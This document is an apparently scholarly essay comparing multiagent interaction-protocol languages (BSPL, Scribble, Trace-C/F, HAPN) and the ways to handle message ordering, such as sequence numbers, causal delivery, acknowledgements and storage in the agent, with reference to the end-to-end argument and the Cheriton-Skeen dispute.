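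One or more parameters form the key, which identifies an enactment. Within an enactment, every other parameter can have only one value. If purchase 1 is for a fig, no message may give its item as jam, although purchase 2 may be for jam.

Each parameter in a message has one of three marks:

- *in*: the sender must already know the value from a message it has sent or received.
- *out*: the sender must not know a value yet, and it creates one by sending the message.
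- *nil*: the sender must not know a value, and the message does not supply one.

For a given enactment, let $K_x$ be the set of parameters whose values agent $x$ knows. Let $I$, $O$ and $N$ be the parameters that a message marks *in*, *out* and *nil*. Agent $x$ may send the message exactly when

$$I \subseteq K_x \qquad\text{and}\qquad (O \cup N) \cap K_x = \varnothing.$$

Sending the message adds $O$ to what the sender knows, and receiving it adds $I \cup O$ to what the receiver knows. An agent can receive a message any time after another agent sends it. In practice, the receiving software rejects messages that contradict values the agent already has.

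A role's projection is just the set of messages it sends or receives. The agent can apply the sending rule using only its own history, so it needs no separate instructions about order.

### Two late messages

In BSPL, Want+WillPay has the following messages.

| Message | From and to | *in* | *out* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want | buyer to seller | | ID, item |
| WillPay | buyer to seller | ID, item | price |

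At the start the buyer knows no values, so it can send only Want. Suppose it sends Want with ID 1 and item fig, then WillPay with ID 1, item fig and price $5, but WillPay arrives first. The seller learns from WillPay that purchase 1 is for a fig at $5, so Want adds no new information when it arrives.

The designer could also leave the item out of WillPay. The buyer would still have to send Want first, because only Want creates an ID. If WillPay arrived first, the seller would know the price of purchase 1 but not the item until Want arrived. With either design, the seller ends up with the same information whatever order the messages arrive in.

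The protocol therefore enforces the SS reading of "before", in which the buyer must send Want first. BSPL cannot express RR, in which the seller must also receive Want first, because none of the marks restricts receiving a message. If the seller must know the item before it responds, the designer can mark the item *in* on the response.

Indirect Payment works the same way with three agents.

| Message | From and to | *in* | *out* |
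|---|---|---|---|
| Offer | seller to buyer | | ID, item, price |
| Accept | buyer to seller | ID, item, price | decision |
| Instruct | buyer to bank | ID, price, decision | instruction |
| Transfer | bank to seller | ID, price, instruction | OK |

The buyer must send Accept before Instruct, because Accept creates the decision that Instruct needs. Suppose the seller offers a fig for $5 as purchase 1, and Transfer reaches the seller before Accept does. The seller's knowledge of purchase 1 grows as follows.

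| Event at the seller | Item | Price | Decision | Instruction | OK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends Offer | fig | $5 | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Receives Transfer | fig | $5 | unknown | pay seller | paid |
| Receives Accept | fig | $5 | yes | pay seller | paid |

Suppose the designer adds a Deliver message from the seller. If Deliver marks OK as *in*, the seller may send Deliver as soon as it receives Transfer, but if Deliver marks the decision as *in*, the seller must wait for Accept. The designer can thus make the seller wait only when its next message depends on information it doesn't yet have.

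### When payment and shipment cross

Flexible Purchase permits three enactments. After Request, Payment may arrive before the seller ships, Shipment may arrive before the buyer pays, or the two messages may cross in transit.

Trace-C and Trace-F have an operator for exchanges that can happen in any order. Trace-C treats it as shorthand for a choice between the possible sequences:

$$Request;\ \bigl((Payment;\ Shipment)\ \lor\ (Shipment;\ Payment)\bigr).$$

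Trace-C rejects the protocol because of this nonlocal choice. When the messages cross, the buyer has followed the first branch and the seller has followed the second.

Chopra and colleagues found that all the sequence-based languages they tested have trouble with this protocol. Trace-F rejects it under every reading of "before", with or without FIFO. Scribble requires one role to make the choice, so if the buyer chooses, the branch that starts with the seller's Shipment is invalid. Some research versions of Scribble have a parallel operator, but Chopra and colleagues suspect it would lead to the same nonlocal choice. HAPN (Hierarchical Agent Protocol Notation), which represents protocols as nested state machines, can describe the first two enactments but not the third, because it assumes synchronous communication.

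The BSPL version needs no choice.

| Message | From and to | *in* | *out* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | buyer to seller | | ID, item |
| Payment | buyer to seller | ID, item | paid |
| Shipment | seller to buyer | ID, item | shipped |

The buyer knows everything it needs to send Payment once it has sent Request, and the seller knows everything it needs to send Shipment once it has received Request. Neither Payment nor Shipment uses or blocks a parameter that the other creates, so the two messages can cross in transit.

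Chopra, Christie and Singh, in *Tools for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Protocols*, ran this protocol through Tango, a tool for checking BSPL protocols. Tango counted 12 possible orders for the six sends and receptions. The rules for sending give the same number, including two orders in which Payment overtakes Request and the seller ships before Request arrives. (The printed list of orders seems to have Payment and Shipment interchanged, since in half of them the seller ships before it has received anything.)

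The difficulty here comes from describing order as sequences of whole exchanges, and other descriptions of order can avoid it. For example, a designer could draw three message sequence charts, one for each enactment. This set passes Alur and colleagues' test for safe realizability, because the charts show sends and receptions separately, and after Request each agent can either send its own message or receive the other's.

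BSPL does not guarantee that the trade succeeds. A buyer that pays only on delivery and a seller that ships only after payment will wait for each other forever. In BSPL, this is the agents' own decision, since either could still send its message. In Trace-C, by contrast, the agents can get stuck because each has entered a branch that only allows it to wait.

### Keys keep simultaneous enactments apart

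In the Pricing protocol, the buyer sends Request, which creates an ID and an item. The seller replies with Offer, which needs the ID and creates a price. In Concurrent Pricing, Chopra and colleagues consider a buyer that runs this protocol several times with the same seller, possibly at once. In their example, enactment 1 is for a fig and enactment 2 is for jam.

| What happens | Scribble, Trace-C and Trace-F with a loop | BSPL |
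|---|---|---|
| The buyer receives Offer 1 before sending Request 2 | allowed | allowed |
| The buyer sends both requests, and the seller answers Request 2 first | not allowed | allowed |
| Request 2 and Offer 1 cross | not allowed | allowed |
| Request 2 overtakes Request 1 | not allowed | allowed |

A loop has to finish one round before starting the next, which rules out the last three cases. The last case also violates FIFO.

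In BSPL, an agent's knowledge is separate for each key. If Request 2 arrives first, the seller knows that item 2 is jam and knows nothing about enactment 1. It can immediately offer jam for $6 under ID 2. When Request 1 arrives, it can offer the fig for $5 under ID 1, and the buyer uses the IDs to match the offers to its requests. The seller cannot send a second offer with a different price under ID 1, because it already knows a price for that enactment.

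Another solution is to attach a conversation identifier to each message without including it in the protocol, as the agent platform JADE does. With such identifiers, Scribble could handle the first three cases. Chopra and colleagues object that developers must then agree on the identifiers separately and manage them in their own code. One identifier may also not be enough. For example, an insurance policy can have several claims, so each claim needs both the policy's identifier and its own.

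These are good reasons to include identifiers in the protocol, but they do not show that order-based languages cannot support simultaneous enactments. In Honda and colleagues' session types, FIFO order applies only within a channel, so even the fourth case would be possible if each enactment had its own channels.

### Safety and liveness

In BSPL, the rules for each agent determine which enactments are permitted, so there is no separate set of global sequences that the projections might fail to reproduce. But agents can still make conflicting decisions or leave an enactment unfinished. Singh therefore calls a protocol safe if no enactment can bind the same parameter more than once, and live if every enactment can still be completed, whatever the agents have sent so far. An enactment is complete when all the parameters in the protocol's heading have values.

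Singh's protocol Abrupt Cancel is live but unsafe.

| Message | From and to | *in* | *out* |
|---|---|---|---|
| order | buyer to seller | | ID, item |
| cancel | buyer to seller | ID, item | outcome |
| goods | seller to buyer | ID, item | outcome |

Suppose the buyer orders a fig as purchase 1 and then sends cancel with the outcome "canceled". Before cancel arrives, the seller sends goods with the outcome "sent". Neither agent knew of an outcome when it sent its message, so both followed the rule, but purchase 1 now has two outcomes. FIFO delivery would not prevent this, because the two messages travel in opposite directions.

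This is a nonlocal choice. Singh writes that BSPL avoids such choices because they make a protocol impossible to enact. Abrupt Cancel can be enacted, but it fails the safety test. A designer could repair the protocol by letting only the seller bind the outcome. The buyer would send a cancellation request, and the seller would reply with either the goods or a confirmation. This adds a message, and the buyer can no longer cancel on its own.

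To check a protocol $P$, Singh translates its rules into a logical formula $C_P$, whose solutions are the possible enactments. The formula includes these conditions:

- An agent receives a message only after another agent has sent it.
- A sender knows all the *in* parameters before it sends a message.
- A sender learns the *out* parameters at the moment it sends the message.
- An agent does not send two messages at the same moment.

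A second formula, $S_P$, is true when agents have sent messages that bind the same parameter. The protocol is safe exactly when $C_P \land S_P$ has no solution. Abrupt Cancel is unsafe because the enactment in which cancel and goods cross is a solution.

The conditions have no solution in which the same agent sends both conflicting messages. Accept and Reject each create a decision, so a buyer that sent both would have to learn the decision at the moment of each send. The two sends would then have to happen at the same moment, which the last condition forbids. When two different agents could send conflicting messages, an earlier choice by one agent has to rule out one of the messages.

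The check for liveness uses two more formulas. $E_P$ is true when an enactment is complete. $L_P$ is true when the agents have sent every message they are permitted to send and the network has delivered them all, but the enactment is incomplete. A protocol is live exactly when $C_P \land E_P$ has a solution and $C_P \land L_P$ has none.

Singh demonstrates both kinds of error with a version of Purchase that includes a shipper. The buyer's accept and reject messages both create a parameter called response, so the buyer can send only one of them. Without this parameter, the buyer can send both, and the shipper may deliver an item the buyer has also rejected. The delivery and the rejection then both bind the outcome. If the designer instead deletes the seller's message to the shipper, the shipper never learns the address. The protocol can still finish if the buyer rejects the offer, but not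 if the buyer accepts, so it is not live.

Together, the formulas for all the checks have 29 clauses for Abrupt Cancel, 99 for Purchase and 207 for a standard request protocol. Tango, a newer tool, is faster because it does not examine every order of independent events. For Flexible Purchase, it reduces the 12 orders to one and checks each property in about a millisecond.

Safety rules out conflicting values, but not every conflict between decisions. For example, a buyer may send Buy before receiving the seller's Rescind, which withdraws the quote. Christie and colleagues have Rescind create a parameter that Buy marks *nil*. The protocol is still safe because the two messages create different parameters. If both created the same parameter, the safety check would detect the conflict.

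The checks also cannot show whether the rules match the designer's intentions. If the seller must not deliver before it receives Accept, but the designer forgets to mark the decision as *in* on Deliver, the protocol can still be safe and live. *Tools* lists checking such requirements as future work.

### The comparison of five languages

Chopra and colleagues compared BSPL with four other languages using seven criteria. Singh created BSPL, and all three authors develop tools for it.

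| Criterion | Scribble | Trace-C | Trace-F | HAPN | BSPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate protocol instances | partial | partial | partial | partial | yes |
| Consistent information | no | no | partial | partial | yes |
| Support for social meaning | partial | partial | partial | partial | yes |
| Concurrent sending and receiving | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Taking part in several protocols | no | no | no | no | yes |
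| Asynchronous communication | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Unordered delivery | no | no | no | no | yes |

Small protocols test most of the criteria. Concurrent Pricing tests separate instances, Flexible Purchase tests concurrency, and Want+WillPay and Indirect Payment test unordered delivery. Scribble doesn't ensure consistent information because it checks the type of a value but not the value itself, so a seller could answer a request for a fig with an offer for jam. Social meaning refers to consequences such as a buyer's commitment to pay for delivered goods. An agent can track that commitment only if the messages identify the purchase and agree on the item and price.

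The results favor BSPL partly because the criteria come from an architecture that BSPL was designed to fit. For example, the architecture requires agents to receive messages whenever they arrive. The comparison also deliberately gives little weight to tools and popularity. However, designers of Scribble and Trace-F commented on drafts, and the Scribble, Trace-F and BSPL protocols were checked with each language's own software.

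Some verdicts depend on strict definitions. Trace-F gets a "no" for unordered delivery, although it accepts some protocols on an unordered network, including Alice's change of reservation under SS. In the test for several protocols, a seller answers a buyer's requests while querying a supplier's catalog. Under Trace-C's definition of correctness, an agent must not send or receive messages from outside the protocol, so this seller violates both of its protocols. A definition that ignored unrelated messages would remove this objection. Combining the two protocols into one does not help in Trace-C, because either the buyer or the seller could then start, which is a nonlocal choice.

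A comparison with different priorities can favor other languages. In a 2018 evaluation cited by Chopra and colleagues, Ancona, Ferrando and Mascardi used ten criteria, mostly about tools. They rated trace expressions, the family that includes Trace-F, above BSPL for self-adaptation and support in programming environments. Ferrando and Mascardi also work on Trace-F, so that comparison has a similar conflict of interest.

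### The costs of BSPL

Values in BSPL never change, which keeps agents consistent even if they receive messages in different orders. But this also makes ordinary updates awkward. To let a seller lower a price from $6 to $5, the designer has to add a version number to the key, so that $6 is the price for purchase 1, version 1, and $5 is the price for purchase 1, version 2. The protocol also needs a message that rules out later versions, or the seller could keep issuing new prices after the buyer has settled on one. HAPN lets a designer change a value directly, but it relies on synchronous communication to keep the agents consistent.

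BSPL messages often repeat information. In Indirect Payment, three of the four messages carry a price that the seller has already set. Some parameters only coordinate the agents, such as the one that stops a buyer from both accepting and rejecting an offer. BSPL also can't send one message to several receivers, so the designer has to write a separate message for each.

Chopra and colleagues report that the designers of HAPN tried writing protocols in BSPL and found it "more of a core calculus than a usable notation". HAPN competes with BSPL, but BSPL's developers largely agree with this criticism. In *Tools*, Chopra and colleagues compare BSPL to an assembly language, the low-level code into which programmers usually translate more convenient languages.

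The tools for BSPL are also less mature than those for session types. *Tools* lists six active tools for BSPL and related languages and rates three as stable: Tango and two Python systems for programming agents. It also acknowledges that its authors cannot yet explain how to build highly scalable systems this way.

### Kiko, Langshaw and Peach

Kiko is designed so that programmers do not have to copy repeated parameters or check the rule for sending messages. Kiko's adapter presents each message the agent may send as a form with the known values filled in. For example, if a buyer in Flexible Purchase has requested a fig and jam and has paid for the fig, the adapter gives it an empty Request form and a Payment form that already contains ID 2 and the item jam.

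The code can fill in several forms at once, and the adapter sends either all the messages or none. A buyer can compare quotes from several sellers and complete only the Buy form with the lowest price. If the code tries to send both Buy and Reject for the same purchase, the adapter sends neither. Christie and colleagues prove that Kiko agents can reach only states the protocol permits. They also prove that for every permitted enactment, some set of agent programs can produce it if all the messages arrive.

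Kiko still requires someone to write the BSPL protocol. *Langshaw*, by Singh, Christie and Chopra, presents a language that describes actions instead of messages. The designer specifies which agents have "sayso" over each piece of information, meaning the authority to set it, and ranks them if there are several. For example, a buyer and a seller may both be able to set a price, with the seller's choice taking priority. The designer can also declare that two actions exclude each other, or that one action prevents another from happening later.

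Langshaw first treats the agents as if they shared a single record and updated it in steps. A compiler then translates the protocol into BSPL and adds the necessary parameters and messages. For example, if the seller has priority over the price, the buyer cannot set it until the seller gives permission. This hides the coordination from the designer, but the agents still have to exchange the extra messages.

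Singh and colleagues prove that every enactment of the compiled protocol corresponds to an enactment of the original. They also tested their checker for Langshaw on 13 protocols. Checking liveness took 0.48 seconds for Purchase, 0.9 seconds for an unsafe version of it, and less than 0.1 seconds for each of the others.

*Peach* (Chopra, Christie and Singh, 2026) lets programmers write agents directly from a Langshaw protocol, without seeing the BSPL version. The same agent code can run on a shared record or over asynchronous messages, using one of three adapters. Prototypes of all three have been built, but the paper does not report their performance. It also proposes that language models could use a Peach adapter as a tool for communicating with other agents, and says this work is under way.

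Changing the adapter can change the outcome even when the agents' code stays the same. Suppose a buyer tries to accept an item at $100 while the seller, who has priority over the price, tries to quote $90.

| Adapter | Result |
|---|---|
| Shared record, updated in batches | If both attempts are in the same batch, the quote succeeds and the acceptance fails. The buyer can try again at $90. |
| Shared record, updated immediately | The first attempt to reach the record succeeds and sets the price. |
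| Asynchronous messages | The buyer asks the seller for permission to set the price. If the seller has already sent its quote, the acceptance fails. |

The seller's priority has no effect when the record updates immediately, because the adapter never compares two attempts. If the buyer's attempt arrives first, the price is $100. With asynchronous messages, the seller's priority takes effect, but the buyer must wait for a reply before setting a price.

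## Ways to supply missing order and what they cost

With Peach's asynchronous adapter, the buyer has to wait for a reply before it can set a price, because the agents need coordination that the network does not provide. Any designer whose protocol needs more order than the network guarantees has to accept a drawback of this kind. The designer can supply the missing order in the delivery software beneath the agents, in the protocol, or in the agents themselves.

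### Numbering messages

The simplest repair is for each sender to number its messages to each receiver. The receiver's software remembers the next number it expects, $n$. When a message numbered $k$ arrives, there are three cases:

- If $k = n$, the software passes the message to the agent, along with any stored messages that come directly after it.
- If $k > n$, it stores the message in a reordering buffer.
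- If $k < n$, it discards the message as a duplicate.

Numbering the messages from each sender to each receiver turns unordered delivery into pairwise FIFO, provided senders retransmit lost messages. This adds one number to each message and requires memory for messages that arrive early. It fixes Want+WillPay for a seller that must receive Want first, but it doesn't help with Indirect Payment or Alice's booking, where no two messages have the same sender and receiver.

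A gap in the numbers does not reveal whether the missing message is late or lost. Either way, everything behind the gap waits.

Some protocols work without numbering every message. In the stream of *m* messages followed by an end marker, the sender could include a count of the *m* messages in the marker. A receiver that has taken two copies and finds a marker with a count of three knows that another copy is coming, so the protocol works even on a bag.

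### Causal delivery

To process Accept before Transfer, the seller's software needs a record that the buyer sent an earlier message. The buyer's software can attach a note to Instruct recording that it has sent the seller one message, and the bank's software copies the note onto Transfer. If Transfer arrives first, the seller's software has the note but no message from the buyer, so it holds Transfer until Accept arrives.

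A matrix clock generalizes this note by counting the messages between every pair of agents. With 100 agents, a plain version attaches 10,000 counts to each message, or 40 kilobytes at four bytes per count. A vector clock, with one count per agent, is enough if every message goes to the whole group, because each member then knows exactly which messages it should have. Suppose a message from agent $i$ carries the list $V$, and a member has so far delivered $D_k$ messages from each agent $k$. The member can deliver the new message when

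$$V_i = D_i + 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad V_k \le D_k \text{ for every } k \ne i.$$

The first condition keeps each sender's messages in order, and the second delays a message until the recipient has received every message its sender had seen before sending it. For 100 agents, the list takes 400 bytes.

In *Lightweight Causal and Atomic Group Multicast*, Birman, Schiper and Stephenson describe CBCAST, a protocol of this kind in the Isis toolkit. CBCAST normally delivers a message as soon as it arrives, and its space overhead is proportional to the size of the sender's groups. Indirect Payment would fit this scheme only if every message went to all three agents. That would double the number of transmissions from four to eight and let the bank see messages that do not concern it.

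Causal delivery still leaves the two independent suppliers unordered, and it does not help Alice, whose messages go to different receivers.

The method relies on agents to keep honest records of messages, though they may have no reason to. If the bank's software drops the buyer's note, the seller may receive Transfer too early. If it inflates the count, the seller may wait for a message that does not exist. *Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Causal Ordering* (2021) proves that causal ordering of messages between individual agents is impossible in an asynchronous system if even one participant may behave arbitrarily. It becomes possible if the network guarantees a maximum transmission time. *Deterministic Causal Order under Byzantine Sybil Tolerance* finds that, for messages with a single receiver, cryptography makes a weaker form of causal order achievable but not the strong form.

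### Changing the protocol

An acknowledgement lets a designer order two messages without an ordering guarantee from the network. If Alice waits for Bob to acknowledge Cancel before she sends Reserve, as in a version by Ferrando and colleagues, the booking satisfies RS, the strictest reading of "before". A buffer at a receiver cannot achieve this, because Carol's software cannot detect that a message to Bob is missing.

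Waiting for an acknowledgement adds a message and a round trip, and Alice can no longer have both her messages in transit at once. The acknowledgement also has to come from the agent that acts on the message, not just the machine that receives it. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) describes how the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, reported the delivery of each message to the sender. This was of little use to applications, which needed confirmation that the other side had acted on the message. If Bob's computer acknowledges Cancel automatically and then crashes, Alice may still be paying for his apartment.

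Often the protocol already contains a reply that can serve as an acknowledgement. In Purchase, the buyer knows that Request has arrived when it receives Offer. Saltzer and colleagues used the same idea in SWALLOW, a distributed storage system. The response to a read request contains the data, so a separate delivery acknowledgement is redundant. Removing these acknowledgements halved the number of messages.

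When two senders are independent, the designer can add a message that links them, as Li and Wies do with *done* in the task scheduler. The second sender then has to wait for the first. If their messages can arrive out of order, the receiver still needs causal delivery or the ability to leave an early message waiting.

Distinct message names, such as *delegate* in the scheduler, have less overhead because they add no messages or delay, but they cannot free a message stuck behind another in a mailbox.

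### Storing messages in the agent

The receiving agent can also accept messages in any order and act once it has the information its next action requires, whereas a reordering buffer waits for a particular sequence number. For example, a seller in a BSPL protocol can act on a Transfer that carries the purchase's identifier, even if Accept has not arrived.

*Understanding the Limitations of Causally and Totally Ordered Communication* (Cheriton and Skeen, 1993) gives two examples, from outside multiagent systems, of messages that identify the earlier messages they depend on. On Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, a reply could arrive before the question. If each reply identifies the question it answers, a reader's software can hold the reply back or display it with a note that the question is missing. In securities trading, one service publishes the price of an option and another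 computes a theoretical price from it. The theoretical price carries the identifier and version number of the price it was based on, so a trader's screen can avoid pairing it with a newer option price.

Storing messages in the agent requires no extra messages and works for any number of senders. It does require memory, identifiers that all the senders use consistently, and a rule for deciding when an agent has enough information. It fails if no message contains the information the receiver lacks. In the original task scheduler, worker $w_2$ can store *half* indefinitely without learning whether another message is coming.

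| Repair | What it cures | What it leaves | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence numbers and a buffer | reordering between one sender and one receiver | order across different senders or receivers | memory, and waiting behind a late message |
| Causal delivery | reordering at one receiver when a chain of messages links the sends | independent senders, order at different receivers | counts on every message, and waiting for unrelated messages |
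| Acknowledgement | a second send that must follow the first reception | choices that two agents make at once | one message and a round trip |
| Message that links two senders | independent sends | overtaking in transit | one message, and less work in parallel |
| Distinct names or counts | messages that a receiver could confuse | messages stuck in a shared queue | a few bytes |
| Storage in the agent | early messages from any sender | information that no message carries | memory and shared identifiers |

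### What one late message costs

Suppose the first message takes 250 ms and every other message takes 50 ms. In Want+WillPay, the buyer sends Want at time 0 and WillPay immediately afterwards, unless it has to wait for an acknowledgement. In Indirect Payment, the buyer sends Accept at time 0, and Instruct follows in the same way. The table shows when the seller can first use WillPay or Transfer, ignoring the agents' computing time.

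| Method | WillPay, nothing late | WillPay, Want late | Transfer, nothing late | Transfer, Accept late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ordering | 50 ms | 50 ms | 100 ms | 100 ms |
| Buffer for each pair | 50 ms | 250 ms | 100 ms | 100 ms |
| Causal delivery | 50 ms | 250 ms | 100 ms | 250 ms |
| Acknowledgement of the first message | 150 ms | 350 ms | 200 ms | 400 ms |

The buffer and causal delivery add delay only when a message is late, whereas the acknowledgement adds 100 ms to every run. When Accept is late, the buffer's 100 ms for a Transfer does not help a seller that needs Accept first, because the buffer has failed to restore the order.

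The effect of waiting depends on what the seller could do with the early message. If it needs both Want and WillPay before it can act, it starts at 250 ms with or without the buffer. But suppose the seller needs only WillPay to run a 150 ms credit check. With no ordering, the check runs from 50 to 200 ms, and the seller is ready to respond when Want arrives at 250 ms. With the buffer, it is ready at 400 ms, and with an acknowledgement, at 500 ms.

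In a longer stream, one late message delays all those behind it, which is called head-of-line blocking. Suppose the buyer sends ten messages 20 ms apart and only the first is late. The other nine arrive between 70 and 230 ms, but the buffer holds them until the first arrives at 250 ms, an average wait of 100 ms. If the buyer instead waits for an acknowledgement after each message, the tenth arrives at 1,150 ms.

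The nine waiting messages also take up 900 bytes of memory, at 100 bytes each, which is trivial for a server but not for a sensor with a few kilobytes. If the gap lasted ten seconds at the same rate, the buffer would need about 50 kilobytes. A device could save memory by dropping the waiting messages, but the sender would then have to retransmit all nine, making 19 transmissions instead of ten.

Chopra and colleagues argue that such overhead rules out FIFO on many small devices, but they report no measurements. The closest measurements come from Plyukhin and colleagues, whose out-of-order choreographies greatly reduced delays in benchmarks on ordinary computers. These results support the claim that waiting for a fixed order can add substantial delay, but they do not show how much of that delay comes from the network's ordering or how small devices would perform.

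Whether blocking does harm also depends on the application. Saltzer and colleagues point out that in a live telephone conversation, holding back later packets until a damaged one has been retransmitted is worse than playing a short silence. The listener can ask the speaker to repeat the sentence. For a recorded voice message, waiting for the retransmission is better, because short delays do no harm and the listener cannot ask for a repetition.

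### The end-to-end argument

Saltzer and colleagues used cases like these to decide which functions belong in a network. Their end-to-end argument is that the network cannot provide a function that only the applications at the two ends can implement completely and correctly. An incomplete version in the network may still improve performance.

Their main example is copying a file from one computer to another. The network, either disk, either computer's memory or the copying software may damage the file. A careful program therefore has the receiving computer read the finished copy back from its disk, compute a checksum and compare it with the original's. This check is necessary even if the network is perfect, and it also catches network errors.

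Help from the network can still be worthwhile. If the network loses one packet in 100, a file of 100 packets arrives intact only 37% of the time, and a file of 1,000 packets almost never does. Resending only the lost packets is much faster than resending the whole file. Saltzer and colleagues treat such help as a performance trade-off and call their argument a guideline, not an absolute rule.

They apply it to FIFO delivery. A network usually guarantees order only within one virtual circuit, a connection between two endpoints. Messages sent on separate circuits or through an intermediate process may arrive out of order. An application that starts actions at several sites therefore needs its own mechanism to control their order. Alice's booking involves actions at several sites, and in Indirect Payment the bank is the intermediate process.

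Chopra and colleagues derive a stricter principle, that correct enactment of a protocol must not rely on the network's ordering guarantees. They argue that these guarantees may be too weak, as FIFO is for Indirect Payment, and may also be stronger than necessary, since they delay unrelated messages.

In the file transfer, the network's checks are redundant because the final checksum covers everything they cover. The first argument works only if the agents' own mechanism likewise handles the cases that FIFO would have handled. A BSPL seller meets this condition because it can store an early WillPay just as it stores an early Transfer. But suppose a designer repairs Indirect Payment by making the buyer wait for an acknowledgement of Accept. This puts Accept before Transfer, but WillPay can still arrive before Want, so a seller that must receive Want first still needs FIFO. And if a protocol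 has only two agents, FIFO's failure among three is no reason to avoid using it.

A better reason for caution is that a guarantee may cover less than programmers assume. Saltzer and colleagues describe a network at MIT that checked packets on each hop between gateways. Programmers assumed this made transmission reliable, but nothing protected the data inside the gateways. One faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes. Many of an operating system's source files passed through it repeatedly, and some were corrupted, so their owners had to check them against old printouts and correct them by hand. FIFO over TCP has a similar gap, because the guarantee ends when software retries a message or opens a new connection. Two agents that must keep their messages in order across reconnections need to number the messages themselves.

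Moving the numbers into the agents would satisfy the principle without removing the delay. A seller whose own software accepts messages only in numerical order waits just as long as one that relies on TCP. TCP also restores order in the receiving computer, so it avoids burdening the machines in between, one of the drawbacks that Chopra and colleagues attribute to low-level functions. The excess order is easier to avoid. If two unrelated protocols use separate connections, a late greeting no longer holds up a purchase.

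Moors's *A critical review of "End-to-end arguments in system design"* treats trust as an important criterion for deciding where to implement a function. Agents that belong to one company can reasonably trust its message broker to keep messages in order, but a seller dealing with strangers has more reason to check the identifiers itself.

### The case for using what the platform provides

Ferrando and colleagues prefer to rely on the platform's guarantees where these are sufficient, rather than add acknowledgements, which make a protocol more complex, harder to maintain and less concurrent. They accept that a protocol that works on any platform may be desirable.

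The figures above support their argument about delay, since a needless acknowledgement adds a round trip to every run, even the great majority where nothing arrives late. Their approach also makes the protocol's dependence on the network explicit, because the designer checks the protocol against a named model of the network. Its weakness is that the designer must know which model applies, which was not obvious even to some platform developers. A later change of platform could also invalidate the check, even if the protocol stays the same.

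Their comparison covers relying on the platform and adding acknowledgements, but not using identifiers and storage in the agent. For Indirect Payment, identifiers and storage avoid both the extra message and the dependence on the network. For Alice, they would help only if the booking platform did the storing. Reserve could name the booking it replaces, and the platform, which carries both messages, could hold Reserve until Bob had received Cancel.

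### The dispute over causally ordered communication

In the early 1990s, researchers argued about the same division of labor for groups of cooperating programs. Isis, developed by Kenneth Birman's group at Cornell, offered both causally ordered delivery and totally ordered delivery, in which all members of a group receive all messages in the same order. Cheriton and Skeen argued that such ordering was usually either too weak or unnecessary, and raised four objections.

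A causal network can deliver messages in the wrong order when the events they report are related through something other than messages. For example, one control program in a factory records in a shared database that work on a batch has started, and then a second program records that it has stopped. Each program announces its change to the group. The network may deliver "stop" before "start" because the order of the two changes was set in the database, not through messages. A version number in the batch's record lets every receiver restore the order, whether or not the network is causal.

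Their second objection is that ordering individual messages does not make a group of updates succeed or fail together. Locks and transactions do, and Cheriton and Skeen argue that a system that has them no longer needs ordered delivery. Their third objection is that applications often need an order that causality does not imply. For example, a trader should receive a theoretical price before the option price it is based on changes again, but the old theoretical price and the new option price may be causally unrelated.

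As part of this objection they claimed that causal delivery cannot even provide causal memory, a fairly weak form of shared memory in which reads respect the order of causally related writes. *When is causal broadcast not enough for causal memory* (2024) re-examines the claim and confirms it. Suppose one process writes 5 to a location while a second writes 2, and both broadcast the change. The second process then reads 5, which means 5 has replaced 2, and later sends a message that reaches a third process. If the third process received the 5 before the 2, it reads 2. Causal delivery allows that order because neither write influenced the other, but causal memory forbids the read of 2 because the second process's read has already ruled it out. Ahamad, Hutto and John's 1991 implementation prevents this by giving each location an owner, which a process must contact before reading if its own copy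 is no longer valid.

The fourth objection is that causal delivery adds delay and uses memory. It must treat every earlier message as a possible cause, even one that had no effect. In Indirect Payment, if the buyer sent the seller a newsletter before Instruct and the newsletter were late, it would hold up Transfer. Cheriton and Skeen also argue that buffering grows quickly with the size of a group, because more messages are in transit at once and each depends on more of the others. They expect the memory that each process needs to grow in proportion to the number of processes, so a group ten times larger would need a hundred times as much memory in total. Their argument is informal and assumes that a fixed proportion of messages are late, and they present no measurements.

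Birman's *A Response to Cheriton and Skeen's Criticism of Causal and Totally Ordered Communication* called their account distorted and incomplete and their criticism of Isis unfair. According to MIT CSAIL's *Cheriton and Skeen* (2013), notes from a reading group on the dispute, he replied that ordering should be judged alongside the other mechanisms Isis combined it with, including virtual synchrony, which coordinates what group members see when one of them fails. He also held that their assumptions about overhead were wrong, and that ordering in the network spares application developers from working out which orders they need.

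*Fast Causal Multicast* (Birman, Schiper and Stephenson, 1990) reported that a new causal protocol, implemented within Isis, ran more than ten times as fast as the system's earlier one. This shows that causal delivery could be much faster than it had been in Isis, but it does not measure the overhead of ordering relative to unordered delivery. It also does not test the prediction about large groups, and Isis was mostly used for small clusters of servers.

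These objections do not all apply equally to interaction protocols. A protocol, as defined here, does not allow coordination through a shared database, so the factory example describes a fault in the specification, which the designer should fix by putting the missing information into a message. False causes remain a problem, because agents that take part in several protocols at once will often send unrelated messages in sequence. Cheriton and Skeen's remedies, version numbers and explicit references to earlier messages, are similar to what BSPL later built into its keys and parameters. They work well when the designer knows which earlier message matters. Birman's argument is stronger when nobody has worked that out, because causal delivery then protects against orders that the designer did not think to rule out.
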